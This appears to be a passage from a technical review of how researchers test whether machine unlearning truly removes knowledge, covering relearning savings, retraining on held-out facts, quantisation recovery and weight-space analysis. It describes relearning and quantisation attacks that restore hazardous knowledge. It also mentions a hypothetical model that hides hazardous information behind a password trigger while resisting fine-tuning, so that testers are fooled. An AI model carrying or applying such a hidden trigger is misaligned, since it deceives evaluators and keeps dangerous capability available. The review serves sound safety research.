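The original model in the matching experiment relearned so much faster than the reference model that the difference was obvious, but a study of speech recognition shows that a real head start can be much smaller. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) wanted to understand why people adopted from abroad as children can relearn the sounds of a birth language they no longer speak faster than people who never knew it. They trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched abruptly to another, and the new training made the models forget the first. No part of the procedure deliberately suppressed the first language, so the size of the effect may not carry over to unlearning methods such as NPO or RMU.

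In the main example, the models learned German for 8,400 updates and then French. To track the loss of German, the researchers connected each model's encoder, the part that processes the sound, to a saved decoder that could still turn German speech into text. After 4,000 updates in French, the pair predicted 25.9% of German word pieces correctly. It scored 25.4% when the decoder received shuffled input instead of the real sound, so by this measure the encoder had become almost useless for German. The models eventually reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models that had learned only French.

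Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. The German-then-French models needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). They needed 12.8% fewer steps than a second control group, which had learned English and then French (10.9% to 14.8%). In the savings formula, S is therefore 0.143 against the first control and 0.128 against the second. These results imply that the English-then-French models needed only about 2% fewer steps than the French-only ones. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German itself, rather than from having changed language before or learned a relative of German.

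To find where the advantage was stored, the researchers swapped groups of encoder layers between the German-then-French and French-only models. After each swap, they trained a small part of the swapped layers on French for 2,000 steps so that those layers would work with the rest of the network, then repeated the German training. The gap between the models was smallest when the researchers swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound before the model distinguishes individual speech sounds. Plantinga and colleagues say in one place that the advantage disappeared and in another that a significant fraction of it did, which seems the safer description.

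A 14% head start is easy to miss in a test with one model of each kind, because differences between random starting weights could hide it. If the French-only model needs 1,000 steps, the German-then-French model needs 857. Plantinga and colleagues could measure this gap because they trained several models with different starting weights for each condition. Savings also don't show what a model kept. These models seem to have kept general features of German sound, but there is no evidence that they kept German words. For a developer worried about pathogens, it matters a lot whether such a head start comes from a few dangerous facts or from general familiarity with biology.

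### Slower than the reference model

Some unlearned models relearn more slowly than the reference model, but this doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning worked especially well. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) reports slower relearning in models that generate images. Mandal and Gottwald trained one model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then made it forget the digit 1. They trained another on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and made it forget male faces. For each dataset, they also trained a reference model on the retain set alone.

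They then fine-tuned every model on 20 images of the forgotten kind for 50 steps, generated 128 images, and had a classifier count how many were of that kind. If p is this fraction for the unlearned model and r is the fraction for the reference model, relative recovery is

|p(50) − p(0)| / |r(50) − r(0)|,

where the number in brackets is the number of fine-tuning steps. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model changed as much as the reference model did. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) after unlearning on MNIST, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The original MNIST model scored 20.7.

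| Unlearning method | FID on MNIST | Relative recovery, MNIST | Relative recovery, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 612 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 267 | 0.32 | not reported |
| Feature unlearning | 25 | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient surgery | 23 | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 22 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 22 | 0.29 | 1.53 |

On CelebA, every tested model recovered between 33% and 53% more than the reference model did from the same 20 photographs, so the models had probably kept something useful about male faces.

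On MNIST, recovery was at most about a third of the reference model's. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign that their method unlearned the digit 1. But the reference model was never trained on 1s, and no model can have less knowledge of them than that, so complete removal would only bring recovery down to about the reference model's level. Something else must explain why it fell further, such as structural damage, training resistance or chance.

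Damage clearly explains the gradient ascent result. The model's FID of 612 means that its images no longer resemble any digit, so its failure to produce 1s doesn't show whether its knowledge of 1s was removed. Ranking the methods by relative recovery alone would put this damaged model first.

Damage is a less obvious explanation for UNO and UNO-S, whose images are almost as good as the original model's. But image quality doesn't measure the ability to learn, and these models may have been slow to learn any new shape. Teaching them a letter of the alphabet as a control task would have tested that. The unlearning might also have left the weights in a state that made 1s in particular hard to relearn. Each figure comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much it would vary with different images or random seeds.

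The low recovery doesn't prove that the models had lost the digit, because damage can hide the effect of retained knowledge here, as it can in savings. A value near 1 would have been better evidence of removal than 0.27, especially if the same models had learned a control task at a normal rate.

### When nobody can retrain the model

Mandal and Gottwald did not compare relearning for their largest model, which generates images from the ImageNet collection, because training a reference model would have cost too much. Developers of large language models usually can't afford a reference model either. They can use several substitutes, each with its own weaknesses.

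One substitute is the pair of filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Another researcher can unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model and compare its learning curve with the filtered one's. The two models have the same design and trained on the same number of tokens. This comparison tests an unlearning method well, but it can't show how that method affected a different developer's model. The filter also removes some harmless text and may miss some hazardous text, so the filtered model may know a little less ordinary biology, and a little more dangerous biology, than an ideal reference model would.

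The comparison also needs both a filtered model and an unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its hazardous capabilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can say how much of the missing capability they restored.

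A second option is to copy TOFU's design on a larger scale. A developer could teach its own model a set of invented facts, make it unlearn them, and use a copy saved before the teaching as the reference. This takes little compute for a model of any size and gives an almost exact comparison. But the model would have learned those facts in a short burst at the end of training, and facts that appear many times across different pretraining documents may be harder to remove.

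Developers could also train small models with and without the target data and extrapolate to larger ones. This requires a reliable rule for how the reference curve changes with model size, and the evidence on this conflicts. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover. They note that this contradicts an earlier result for GPT-2 language models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). That paper filtered out medical knowledge while trying to keep related subjects such as biology.

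Lee, Foote and colleagues' results suggest another substitute reference, a copy of the unlearned model distilled into new weights. If the unlearned model relearns much faster than a copy that gives the same answers, the difference probably comes from something in the old weights. The copy has to be as capable as the unlearned model on everything else, or it may learn slowly just because it is weaker. Making a copy that good could take almost as much compute as retraining.

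For recent events or newly published books, an older model may stand in for a true reference model. Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5 this way to test questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. An older model can show whether the fine-tuning data alone raise the score. But it usually also differs from the unlearned model in size, design and general ability, so it gives only a rough idea of how many steps a true reference model would need.

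These substitutes have different faults, so a tester who can run two should report both. Suppose an unlearned model needs 200 steps to reach the threshold, while one substitute needs 150 and another needs 250. Savings are then −0.33 against the first and 0.20 against the second, so the tester can't tell whether the unlearned model relearned the knowledge faster or slower than a model that never had it would learn it.

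## What shows that unlearned knowledge is still in the weights?

When two substitute references disagree, a learning curve can't show whether the model kept any of the knowledge. If the model produces forgotten facts after a test that could not have taught them, that is much clearer evidence that they were still in the weights. For such a test, a tester can train the model on other forgotten facts, train it only on retained data, or change it without training.

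### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the weights contain, not by what the model answers. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Imagine a world where the year was 1949, and where developers trained and then unlearned a model in exactly the same way. If unlearning removed the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two worlds a model came from. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning procedure, removal means

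I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by fine-tuning. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, split the set at random into T and V, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. They call this retraining on T, or RTT, and it is a larger version of Hu and colleagues' test on held-out facts. It works only if the facts are independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them could not guess the last. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that the game *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. If the facts are independent, the tester can train on T for as long as necessary without teaching the model the facts in V. But the training may undo whatever was suppressing answers of that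 kind in general, and the facts in V would then return too.

The four datasets differ in how certain this independence is. Years contains twentieth-century events and their dates. For MMLU, Deeb and Roger put each subject entirely in T or V. They cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The unlearning data were plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and tests used four-option multiple-choice questions.

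They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. After RTT, they calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) / (original model's accuracy on V),

with both models fine-tuned on T. The rate was above 88% for every method on all three datasets of facts from pretraining. This formula makes no allowance for guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 70%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model would still have about 83% of the original's advantage over chance. Stronger unlearning did not change the result much. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the forgotten years.

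They also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above chance, so training on T taught it little or nothing about V. No such model exists for the other three datasets, because Llama 3 learned their facts in pretraining. Some of the recovery on WMDP may then come from patterns in the answer options, such as the longer correct answers that O'Brien and colleagues noticed. The Years result is harder to explain this way, because its options are all four-digit dates.

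The test could also miss knowledge that is there, so Deeb and Roger tried it on a model in which they had hidden some. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held them all. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays was still 82%. RTT quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%. It can therefore find facts that unlearning has hidden selectively, at least when they are hidden in this artificial way.

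A reader of Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* objected that the test might be too strict. Even perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole in the shape of Harry Potter, so that a little fine-tuning on the books would restore the rest. A reply in the same discussion points out that a malicious user could exploit such a hole too. The definition of removal also answers the objection, because if the hole's shape depends on what used to fill it, the weights still contain information about the missing material. Otherwise, fine-tuning on *Pac-Man*'s release date can't help the model work out whether Juan Carlos became king in 1975 or 1978.

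Researchers still use this test, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to models with nearly the same accuracy before fine-tuning, so that the models' gains are easier to compare. But independent facts are often hard to find. Deeb and Roger say their method can't easily test the unlearning of a general skill such as coding, because practice on some coding problems helps with others.

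### Training on retained data alone

RTT trains the model on part of the forget set, whereas Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained on none of it in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs. Training such a model takes about three hours, so they could also train one from scratch without those 500 photographs as the reference model.

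Siddiqui and colleagues chose photographs of the most unusual airplanes, which a classifier often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. A classifier that has seen thousands of other airplanes will recognise a typical one whether or not it trained on that picture, so forgetting the picture makes no visible difference. The reference model recognised just under half of the unusual ones.

They then fine-tuned every model for ten passes through the retain set. The reference model's score on the forgotten airplanes barely changed, but the scores of models unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random labels rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten photographs, and the same fine-tuning didn't improve the reference model, so the other models' gains must have come from traces of those photographs in their weights. The result was similar when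 the forget set was 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes.

Even a model that scores as low as the reference model can recover in this way. One method continues training on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. After 100 passes, the model recognised 42% of the forgotten airplanes, but fine-tuning on the retain set raised this to 66%. A tester who saw only the 42% score would have thought that the model had forgotten at least as much as a retrained one.

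The evidence from larger photographs is weaker. On the Imagenette dataset, SCRUB had barely unlearned the forget set, leaving accuracy at 86%. Fine-tuning raised this to 93%, while the reference model's accuracy fell from 68% to 64%. Most of the final gap between the models existed before fine-tuning.

More of the forgotten material also returns if the model has seen the fine-tuning data before. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test photographs that the model had never trained on, less of the forgotten material returned. This suggests that the retain set does more than refresh the model's knowledge of what airplanes look like, although the experiment doesn't show what else it does.

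Language models can recover facts after training on data even further from the target. For example, Fan and colleagues' NPO model recovered hazardous knowledge after training on maths problems. But language models can sometimes work out a missing fact from other facts, which an image classifier can't do with an unusual photograph, so the reference model may regain some of the forgotten material too.

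This happens in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). An embedding model gives each entity and each relation a list of numbers, and uses these lists to rank possible facts. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, made such models unlearn some facts and then continued training them on true facts, none of them from the forget set. They gave a retrained model the same extra training and calculated

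leakage = (M_u,after − M_u,before) − (M_r,after − M_r,before),

where u is the unlearned model, r is the retrained one, and M is the mean reciprocal rank of the forgotten facts. A fact that the model ranks first counts as 1, and a fact that it ranks fourth counts as ¼. If the unlearned model rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the retrained one from 0.10 to 0.15, leakage is 0.15, because the retrained model's rise accounts for the other 0.05.

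Fazel and colleagues found positive leakage for both of the existing unlearning methods they tested, on every graph and every type of embedding. In one case, a model unlearned with GraphDPO ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After the extra training, it regained about as much as unlearning had taken away, on top of what the retrained model regained. They trace this recovery to the numbers for entities that appear in both forgotten and retained facts. Unlearning moves those numbers and makes some true facts less believable to the model, so further training on the true facts moves them back.

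Some attacks raise accuracy so much even in a retrained model that its gain has to be subtracted from the unlearned model's gain. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested classifiers retrained without one class of images, for ten different classes. An existing relearning attack called PRA raised their accuracy on the missing class from 0% to between 39% and 86%. These classifiers had never been trained on that class, so the same rise in an unlearned model would be very weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

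### Recovery without any training

Quantisation changes a model without teaching it anything. It stores each weight with fewer bits, usually so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, by rounding the weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding can bring back knowledge that a model appeared to have lost. With N bits, the rounded weight is

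Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, Δ is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits.

Suppose that unlearning moves one of these weights from 30 to 31. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, so quantisation erases the change. With 8 bits, 30 becomes 29.7 and 31 becomes 31.25, so the change survives. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the general condition that a change survives only if it moves the weight into a different rounding interval. If the weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of 1 has a 4% chance of surviving with 4 bits and a 64% chance with 8.

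Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly because developers want to keep the model useful. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while ordinary training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003. A retain term also holds the weights near their original values. Rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits may therefore give almost the same weights as rounding the original.

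Zhang and colleagues tested this on both MUSE datasets. The table shows how well each model could continue passages from the Harry Potter books word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives each model's score at full precision on questions about material it was meant to keep. The KL term keeps the unlearned model's output probabilities on the retain set close to the original model's.

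| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
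| NPO with KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

The scores of three unlearned models rose to between 66 and 76 after 4-bit rounding, while the retrained model's score stayed at about 14. Zhang and colleagues calculate that models unlearned by methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding used no training data, so the extra knowledge can only have come from the weights.

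The scores on retained material also fit the explanation. Rounding to 4 bits normally makes a model worse, and it lowered the original model's score from 66.9 to 50.5. But it raised the score of NPO with the KL term from 35.1 to 50.4, and that of gradient ascent with the KL term from 33.7 to 51.3. The three models ended up with almost the same score, as they should if rounding had given them nearly the same weights. GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, gave similar results on the news articles.

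The evidence is weaker for the other methods. The score rose to 17.9 for gradient difference, only a little above the retrained model's, although the model also regained many answers to questions about the books. It rose to 7.0 for NPO without a retain term, which is below the retrained model's score. It stayed at 0 for gradient ascent, but that model also scored 0 on the material it was supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues call this apparent success misleading because the model had stopped working.

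### Reading the stored knowledge directly

All these tests infer what the weights contain from what a model does. In a small enough network, researchers can look at the weights themselves. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained networks with only two layers on logical formulas such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈),

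where each x is either true or false. Each group in brackets is a clause, and the network has to answer yes if every variable in at least one clause is true. The actual formulas had between four and eight clauses, each with four to eight variables.

Some neurons in the first layer, called positive neurons, have large weights on the variables of a particular clause and push the answer towards yes. Negative neurons respond to stray variables and push it towards no. These weights show which clauses the network has stored, so each clause can stand for one piece of knowledge.

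Kodama and colleagues made the networks unlearn one or two clauses using gradient ascent, task-vector subtraction or a form of distillation in which a new network with random weights learns to copy the original, using only data that leaves out the target clause. They chose settings that reduced detection of the target clause to zero in a test formula while preserving the other clauses as well as possible. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps on examples of only the target clause, only the other clauses, or all the clauses. They counted the target clause as recovered when the network detected at least 80% of the cases in which it was true.

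The table gives the median number of steps to recovery for formulas whose clauses share no variables. Distance is the cosine distance between the original and unlearned weights, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Target clause only | Other clauses only | All clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
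| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | none recovered | none recovered |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the direction of the weights, even though the networks no longer detected the clause. The knowledge was still in the weights, but a small change had stopped it from affecting the answer. Many of these networks detected the clause again after training only on other clauses. When clauses shared variables, the proportion of networks that never recovered fell from 54% to 17% with gradient ascent and from 17% to zero with task vectors.

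Training on other clauses could bring the target back by accident, if almost any small movement is enough to undo a small change. It could also push the weights back the way they came. To find out, Kodama and colleagues took the weights that connect a neuron to one clause's variables and drew two arrows from their values after unlearning. One arrow, d₀, leads to the original weights and the other, d_f, leads to the weights after fine-tuning. They then measured how much of d_f runs along d₀:

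parallel fraction = ‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖,

where d_f∥ is the part of d_f that is parallel to d₀. Suppose that unlearning lowers four weights by 0.1 each. If fine-tuning raises all four by the same amount, the fraction is 1. If it raises two and lowers two by the same amount, the fraction is 0.

After fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, the average fraction of the target clauses' weight movement that lay along the line between the original and unlearned weights was between 0.98 and 1.00 with both methods. Movement in a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The measure doesn't distinguish movement back towards the original weights from movement further away, but the model could detect the target clauses again, which suggests that the weights moved back. The weights for clauses that hadn't been unlearned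 also moved mostly along this line. Fine-tuning therefore seems to restore the old arrangement as a whole, including the target clause.

The distilled network's weights, by contrast, had almost nothing in common with the original's, and training on the other clauses did not bring back the target within 60 steps. When clauses shared variables, 6% of these networks recovered, at step 59. This is what we would expect if the knowledge had been removed. The network could still learn the target clause in 17 steps from examples of that clause alone. If we use it as a rough reference model, savings are 0.59 for gradient ascent and 0.41 for task vectors.

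These step counts need some caution, because 80% detection covers only cases where the correct answer is yes. Kodama and colleagues describe the target data as examples that satisfy the target clause, so a network might have reached 80% partly by answering yes more often. They also measured false alarms, but the table of recovery times doesn't include them. A general shift towards answering yes can't easily explain the whole difference between methods, since the distilled networks trained on the same examples of other clauses and did not start detecting the target.

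Surprisingly, the distilled network never relearned the target clause from the full data, which included examples of it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the network had built a new arrangement of weights around the other clauses that left little room for another. The network may also simply have seen too few examples of the target. If all clauses appeared equally often, only one example in four to one in eight would have been about a given target. Sixty steps on the full data would then contain about as many of these examples as 8 to 15 steps on the target alone, and the distilled network needed 17 such steps. The gradient ascent network needed only 9 steps on the full data, probably because examples of the other clauses also helped restore its old weights.

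A tester who had only the full data would have seen no relearning in the distilled network. It would be correct to conclude that the clause had been removed, but the flat curve would not be good evidence for this. The same network readily learned the clause from other data, and a network that had never known the clause might have had just as much trouble with the full data. Reading the weights gives much better evidence, since they showed no sign of the old arrangement, but nobody can yet read a large language model's weights in this way.

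### What failure to recover proves

When a test brings nothing back, we know only that this particular route did not reach whatever the model may have kept. Deeb and Roger's description of a good unlearning method makes the reason clear. Such a method has to minimise

max over all attacks of (accuracy on V after the attack),

but a tester can try only some attacks. The best score among them is a lower limit on how much an attacker could recover, and another attack can only raise it.

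In image classifiers, whether forgotten knowledge came back depended on the method used to recover it. Fine-tuning on the retain set had brought nearly everything back. Siddiqui and colleagues also quantised their unlearned models of the same kind, and accuracy on the forgotten airplanes did not rise above its full-precision level until the models broke down at around 8 bits. Some of the broken models then labelled every picture an airplane, which gave them a perfect but meaningless score on the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning in language models is more vulnerable to rounding because these models have many more weights and unlearning changes each one very little.

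A simple privacy test also failed to detect the hidden knowledge. It used a model's loss to predict whether the model had trained on a given photograph. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, so by this test SCRUB had removed all trace of the photographs.

Some newer unlearning methods resist quantisation. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that makes larger changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With this method, gradient ascent with the KL term kept a score of about 16 on the Harry Potter passages after 4-bit rounding, whereas without it the score rose from 24 to 76. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery with either 8 or 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduces recovery by perturbing only about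 0.1% of the parameters. These results show that the changes are large enough, or well enough placed, to survive rounding, but such changes can still leave knowledge in the model that fine-tuning can recover.

RTT has given a negative result that is hard to interpret. On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored between 80% and 100%, guessing would give a rate between 25% and 31%, so these two methods may have left almost nothing for the test to find. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are easier to reverse than facts from pretraining. If so, tests on TOFU may overrate unlearning.

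The birthday result also depended on whether a few names appeared twice in the dataset. In an earlier version they did, with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information. Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference, so it is hard to be sure that the corrected result reflects removal rather than some other sensitivity of the test.

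A negative result is stronger evidence if the tester has shown that the same test can find hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with the frozen layers. It is also stronger if the model still works. Ataee and Triantafillou gave three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B a fixed amount of relearning and report that none regained more than about one percentage point. The models were still broken afterwards, so their low scores are weak evidence of what their weights contained.

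Even a well-tested test can miss knowledge that unlearning has hidden in a way the tester did not anticipate. Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if an unlearning method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because restoring the facts in T would then not restore those in V. A comment on Roger's essay describes a more worrying hypothetical case, in which a developer makes a model withhold hazardous information unless the prompt contains a password, and also finds a way to make the model resist fine-tuning. Outside testers with full access to the weights could then conclude that the information was gone, even though anyone who knew the password could still get it.

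## How can retained knowledge be slow to return?

A model can relearn slowly even if nobody designed it to resist fine-tuning. The number of steps it needs depends on the shape of the loss around its weights as well as on what it already knows.

### Why gradient descent can be slow

Suppose that a model has only two weights, which differ from their best values by x and y, and that the loss is

L = ½(λ₁x² + λ₂y²).

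The curvatures λ₁ and λ₂ set how steeply the loss rises as each weight moves away from its best value. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a learning rate η from each weight, so every step multiplies x by (1 − ηλ₁) and y by (1 − ηλ₂). Let λ₁ be the larger curvature. If η is greater than 2/λ₁, x grows in magnitude with each step and training diverges. The steeper direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights.

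With η = 1/λ₁, x falls to zero in one step, while y shrinks only by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step. Here κ = λ₁/λ₂ is the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The number of steps needed to cut y to a thousandth of its starting value is

ln(1000) / −ln(1 − 1/κ),

which comes to 66 steps if κ is 10 and 6,905 if κ is 1,000.

Neither figure depends on whether the model ever knew the material. Two models could give the same answers and be equally far from their best weights, yet one could take a hundred times as long to reach them. A long delay therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

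A high condition number doesn't guarantee slow relearning either. If λ₁ is 1,000, λ₂ is 1 and both weights start at a distance of 1, the loss is 500.5. The first step brings it below 0.5, because almost all of the loss came from the steep direction. Relearning is slow only if the knowledge depends mainly on the flat direction.

### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn this argument into a measure of unlearning. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its loss is above the lowest reachable loss, L*, at each step:

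RCD = Σ (Lₜ − L*), for t from 0 to K.

If the excess loss starts at 4 and halves at every step, the delay approaches 8. It approaches 16 if the excess starts at 8 and halves at every step, and 40 if it starts at 4 but falls by only 10% per step. A long delay can therefore come from a high starting loss or a slow decline, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

For gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ₁, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most κ(L₀ − L*), where κ is the condition number of the forget-set loss at the unlearned weights. The proof requires a convex loss, so that training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss. They also assume that training always reaches the best weights and that the condition number falls during training. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, and it usually has directions with almost no curvature, which make κ so large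 that the upper bound is of little use. A higher upper bound also doesn't necessarily mean a longer delay.

Tran and Woo's unlearning method nevertheless tries to increase both κ and the starting loss. At each step it trains on the retain set, applies weak gradient ascent to the forget set, and mixes random noise into the weights. The noise may really erase knowledge, as it seemed to do in UNDO, but a longer relearning delay can't show that it did. They also treat the longest delay as the best, although a model that never had the data would learn it after a finite delay.

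Tran and Woo's experiments show how damage can raise the score. In one test, an image classifier had to forget a random 30% of its training pictures. The existing method SALUN produced a long delay, but it left the classifier only 57% accurate on the pictures it was meant to keep, compared with 93% for a retrained classifier. Tran and Woo's method with noise alone left it 88% accurate.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter too. Tran and Woo made Stable Diffusion, an image generator, unlearn nudity and measured its relearning delay with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight and so partly evens out differences in curvature. Adding gradient ascent and noise to the unlearning method SALUN lowered the nudity score from 0.50 to 0.25, but the delay also fell, from 530 to 507, so the version that had apparently forgotten more relearned slightly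 faster. Tran and Woo attribute this reversal to Adam.

### Changes in minor components

A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance. The dominant components account for most of the variation and the minor components for little. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measures how much of the change made by unlearning is reversed by relearning along each component v:

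recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·v / (hᵤ − h₀)·v,

where h₀, hᵤ and hᵣ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A ratio of 1 means complete reversal. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor components.

The paper derives an approximate formula for this,

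recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. This is the two-weight example again, with variance in place of curvature. If a given number of steps reverses 90% of the change along one component, it reverses only 2.3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90% there takes a hundred times as many steps.

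The formula therefore predicts that relearning will be delayed, not that the knowledge has been removed, and it assumes the network is approximately linear. The paper also argues that gradients along minor components cancel out across examples, which would prevent full recovery no matter how long training lasted. Even then, the weights might still contain the knowledge in a form that this kind of training can't recover.

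Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which follows from this analysis, removes the average activation and the dominant components from the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the remaining components. The paper tests MCU using Deeb and Roger's relearning test, RTT. It combines MCU with either RMU or MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. Some versions also use CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients.

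Four of the twelve pairs in the paper's main results start within one point of each other, which makes them the fairest comparison:

| Forgotten material | Method | Before relearning, without / with MCU | After relearning, without / with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7% / 28.8% | 54.6% / 53.9% |
| WMDP biology | MLP Breaking | 29.9% / 29.1% | 58.8% / 57.5% |
| WMDP biology | MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1% / 22.8% | 29.7% / 26.4% |
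| Dates of events | RMU and CIR | 30.7% / 31.7% | 37.4% / 33.7% |

MCU lowered the final score by about one point without CIR and by three to four points with it. Some of the paper's larger improvements are partly due to different starting scores. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut the gain from 17.0 points to 5.7. But the starting score was also 5.7 points higher, so the final score fell only from 37.2% to 31.6%.

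A test that removed different sets of eight directions from the unlearning loss gives better support for the proposed mechanism. Before relearning, the biology scores were all between 21.6% and 22.8%. After relearning, they reached 26.4% when the eight were the dominant directions, 29.3% when they were middling components and 29.7% when they were random.

The final score of 26.4% is close to guessing. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. The result fits both removal and the paper's own account of retained knowledge that returns slowly. We can't tell which is right without a much longer run or a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

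### Distance in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning unlearned image classifiers on retained pictures restored knowledge of the forgotten ones. To look for an explanation, they measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. The methods most vulnerable to this recovery, such as SCRUB, had moved the weights only a little, and methods that moved them further tended to resist it better.

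They also tested models along the line between the two sets of weights,

(1 − a)θ₀ + aθᵤ, for a from 0 to 1,

where θ₀ is the original weights and θᵤ the unlearned ones. Accuracy stayed high all the way from the original model to the one unlearned with SCRUB. Between the original and the retrained model it collapsed partway, which means that a barrier of high loss separates them. The more resistant of the existing methods also produced such a barrier.

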